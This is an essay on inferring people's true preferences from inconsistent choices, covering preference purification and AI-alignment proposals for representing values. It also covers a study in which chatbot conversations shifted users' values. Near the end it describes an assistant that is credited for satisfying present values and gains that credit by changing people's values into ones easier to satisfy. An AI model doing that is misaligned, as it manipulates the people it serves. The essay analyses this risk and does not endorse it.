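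This leaves many cases undecided. Bernheim and Rangel would discard "suspect" choices, made in conditions that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. Such conditions can be hard to identify. In a 1998 experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, and more of them chose unhealthy snacks when asked in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Hunger may have distorted their judgement, but if the snack was going to arrive when they were hungry again, hunger may also have helped them imagine what they would want. Discarding the hungry choices would lead a planner to infer a preference for apples over Mars bars, and discarding the others would reverse that inference.

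Other economists assume that a consistent preference lies beneath people's inconsistent choices, and try to reconstruct it. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. For example, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They suggest fitting prospect theory to the answers, then removing the loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities, as expected utility theory requires.

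Suppose an operation has a 50% chance of giving the patient 2 more years of good health and a 50% chance of costing her 1 year. To keep things simple, let years count in proportion and leave the probabilities undistorted. If her answers imply that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the operation is worth

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 1 = −0.125

to her, and she would refuse it. Without loss aversion it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the doctor operates. Purification has overruled the patient on the assumption that her greater concern about losing a year was a mistake. She might have called it one of her values.

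### The agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues object that this method supposes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. Psychologists have theories about the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would form its preferences. Infante and colleagues doubt that the agent could be what Daniel Kahneman called System 2, the slow, reflective kind of thinking, as some economists might suggest. System 2 evolved later, on top of older and faster processes, so they see little reason to expect it to work out a full set of preferences on its own.

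Infante and colleagues base their main argument on a cafeteria where an ordinary man called Joe takes whichever food is displayed more prominently, cake or fruit. The economists they criticise would say that Joe's true preference is the one he would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but shares Joe's feelings. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that his reasons don't make either one better overall. He also feels drawn to whichever food is at the front. Following that feeling breaks no rule of good reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

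If a rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, and there would be no reason to think that Joe had that preference all along.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical gas and electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff is mistaken, because everyone agrees that paying less is better. People also sometimes correct themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage once made a pair of choices between gambles that violated his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, saw that most of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and changed one of his answers. He needed no hidden agent to do this. But another person could look at the same tickets and keep both answers.

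Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent either. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for it, sometimes binges on sweet things and always regrets it. Her concern for her health and her regret are real attitudes, and enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack, but they don't accept his defence of purification.

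Hausman seems right about the woman who binges. Nearly all her other attitudes favour fruit, so a modeller can correct her choice without inventing a preference. Infante and colleagues seem right about Joe, because he has no attitudes that favour either food and a modeller who gives him a "true" preference has made it up. Consistency alone can't identify a true preference in such cases, because a student would be equally consistent in valuing the mug at any price from $3.12 to $7.12.

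### Four proposals from AI alignment

Some AI researchers have proposed storing something richer than a ranking of outcomes. Besides Sotala's paper and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, there is Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. A fourth proposal comes from Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

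| Proposal | What a model would store | How developers would elicit it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Concepts, with the good or bad feelings attached to them | Find out what the person experiences as rewarding, then map the feelings | Findings from psychology |
| Armstrong | Many partial preferences, with weights, and preferences about preferences | Identify the comparisons people make in their own minds | Theoretical arguments |
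| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Separate evaluations of each option, and standards for the AI system's role | Negotiation among the people affected | Philosophical arguments |
| Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman | What a person attends to in a kind of choice, and which ways of choosing people think wiser | Interviews by a chatbot, then judgements by other participants | A trial with 500 Americans |

Kaj Sotala starts from the idea that a preference without its reasons can't adapt to new circumstances. For example, American law once held that landowners owned all the air above their land. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. A machine that had stored only the preference "my land should extend upwards for ever" would have banned flying, while one that had stored why people like to own land could have recognised that planes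 hardly interfered with what they valued about it.

Sotala suggests that a value is a concept that covers situations where a person has been rewarded before, and that the person has come to care about for its own sake. On his theory, the brain marks such concepts with affect, a feeling of good or bad. One study found that teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala would give more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, which would help the unwilling addict if he no longer enjoys the drug. He concedes that the theory is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

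Armstrong wants to build a utility function from parts that may conflict. When the commuter imagines herself lying on the ice and thinks "that would be worse", she has a partial preference, because she has compared two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Preferences about preferences then adjust the weights of these partial preferences. Suppose an addict's craving for a drug has a weight of 3 and his concern for his health has a weight of 2. The total is 3 − 2 = 1 in favour of taking the drug. If his wish to be free of the craving halves the craving's weight, the total becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the utility function ranks taking the drug below abstaining.

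There may be nothing in the addict's mind that determines whether that wish should halve the craving's weight or cut it by only a tenth, in which case the addict would still prefer the drug. A commenter on the agenda objected that he has no picture of tea or coffee until someone offers him one, and that the picture then depends on how they ask. Armstrong answered that broader tastes could decide such cases. He accepted that different versions of the method could give different results, and hopes that many of those results would be acceptable. This aim is more modest than finding a person's true utility function, and it fits his earlier theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal one.

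Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. A navigation app, for example, might be required to warn people about ice and forbidden to talk them out of keeping a promise. Users can accept these standards even if they disagree about how bad a fall is. The app then needs less information about each user, which makes some of the problems with inferring values less urgent. But the standards don't specify what the commuter values, and the app still needs that information when it has to recommend one of two permissible paths.

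Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman identify a value with what a person attends to when choosing. Someone deciding how to comfort a friend might attend to whether the friend wants advice and to what she isn't saying. These count as values only if the person attends to them as part of what matters in the situation, not just as a means to something else. In their trial, a chatbot asked participants how an AI should respond to divisive questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then turned each participant's answers into a short list of things to attend to. Other participants read about someone who had moved from one list to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Together, these judgements form a "moral graph", in which the lists that people consider wiser rank highest.

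About 89% of the participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. These are good results for a process meant to settle disagreements, but they measure satisfaction and don't show that the lists predict what people choose or that people would produce the same lists a week later. People can also attend closely to things they don't value, as an addict may with a drug. The method relies on participants to say which of the things they attend to matter, so it needs honest and perceptive answers, as the other proposals do. Because a language model conducts the interview, the results also depend on whether talking to one changes what people say they value.

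### Values that shift during a conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant gave written advice on three real dilemmas that other people had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each one, they answered 19 questions from a values questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner", and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text about the dilemma written by a language model.

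The main measure was personal focus, the importance people gave to openness to change and self-enhancement minus the importance they gave to conservation and self-transcendence. On a six-point scale, the change from the first dilemma to the second was larger in the chatbot groups than among the readers:

| Chatbot | Extra rise in personal focus | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
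| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A shift of half a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People rated concern for others almost as highly as before, but it became less important relative to their other values.

By the third dilemma, which everyone worked on without AI, the differences had almost vanished, and none was statistically significant. People who had talked to a chatbot fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The readers, who were the comparison group, rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

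The result is fairly convincing because three different chatbots produced it and the researchers had preregistered the study. Its cause is less clear. The chatbot groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so extra thinking might have had the same effect without a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards the values of rich Western countries, but the experiment didn't test this. They also didn't score which side people's advice took, so we don't know whether the shift affected any decision. How much people liked their chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved.

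Other changes last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise in which people persuaded themselves to care more about others, and researchers could still detect the effects four weeks later. People's broader priorities usually change over years.

### Which self should a model represent?

Sen noted that if someone chooses x today and y next month, an observer can hardly tell whether the person is inconsistent or has changed tastes. The modeller has to decide which it is, because an inconsistency may need correcting, while a change of taste means replacing the old data.

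A model used to forecast a choice should represent the person's values at the moment she makes it. According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, the values active during a decision predict it best. So if someone has just talked to a chatbot about a job offer, a forecast of what she'll do in the next few minutes should include the shift towards achievement. An assistant that advises her on the job needs a different model, because she will live with the decision long after the shift has faded. The assistant could measure her values before the conversation, or wait and ask again.

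Lasting changes in preferences are harder to handle. In the 1970s the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. Both the young man and the older one are sincere, and each has a consistent set of preferences. His wife could not work out which of them to obey by collecting more data about his choices.

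An assistant that gets credit for satisfying someone's present values can also succeed by changing them into values that are easier to satisfy. This is a problem for what would be the simplest rule, always following the person's present values. Sotala considers letting an AI nudge people in this way if their existing values approve. Under that condition, the addict could accept help to lose his craving, and the nobleman could refuse an assistant that offered to make him content with being rich.

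Asking the earlier self for permission works best for changes that the assistant would cause. If it applied to all changes, people could never outgrow the opinions they held at twenty. Asking the future self doesn't always help either, because the choice may determine who that self will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the decision to have a child. A person might come to care most about the child if they become a parent, or about their freedom if they don't. If they would be glad of either choice, they can't decide by asking which one they would later approve of.

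A model can at least keep the information needed for these decisions. It could store each estimate of a person's values with its date and circumstances, including whether the person had just been talking to an AI, and keep older estimates when newer ones conflict with them. The nobleman's wife would then know that her husband's socialism had lasted ten years and how gradually it had faded. She would still have to decide whether a promise to the young man still binds her when the older man objects.
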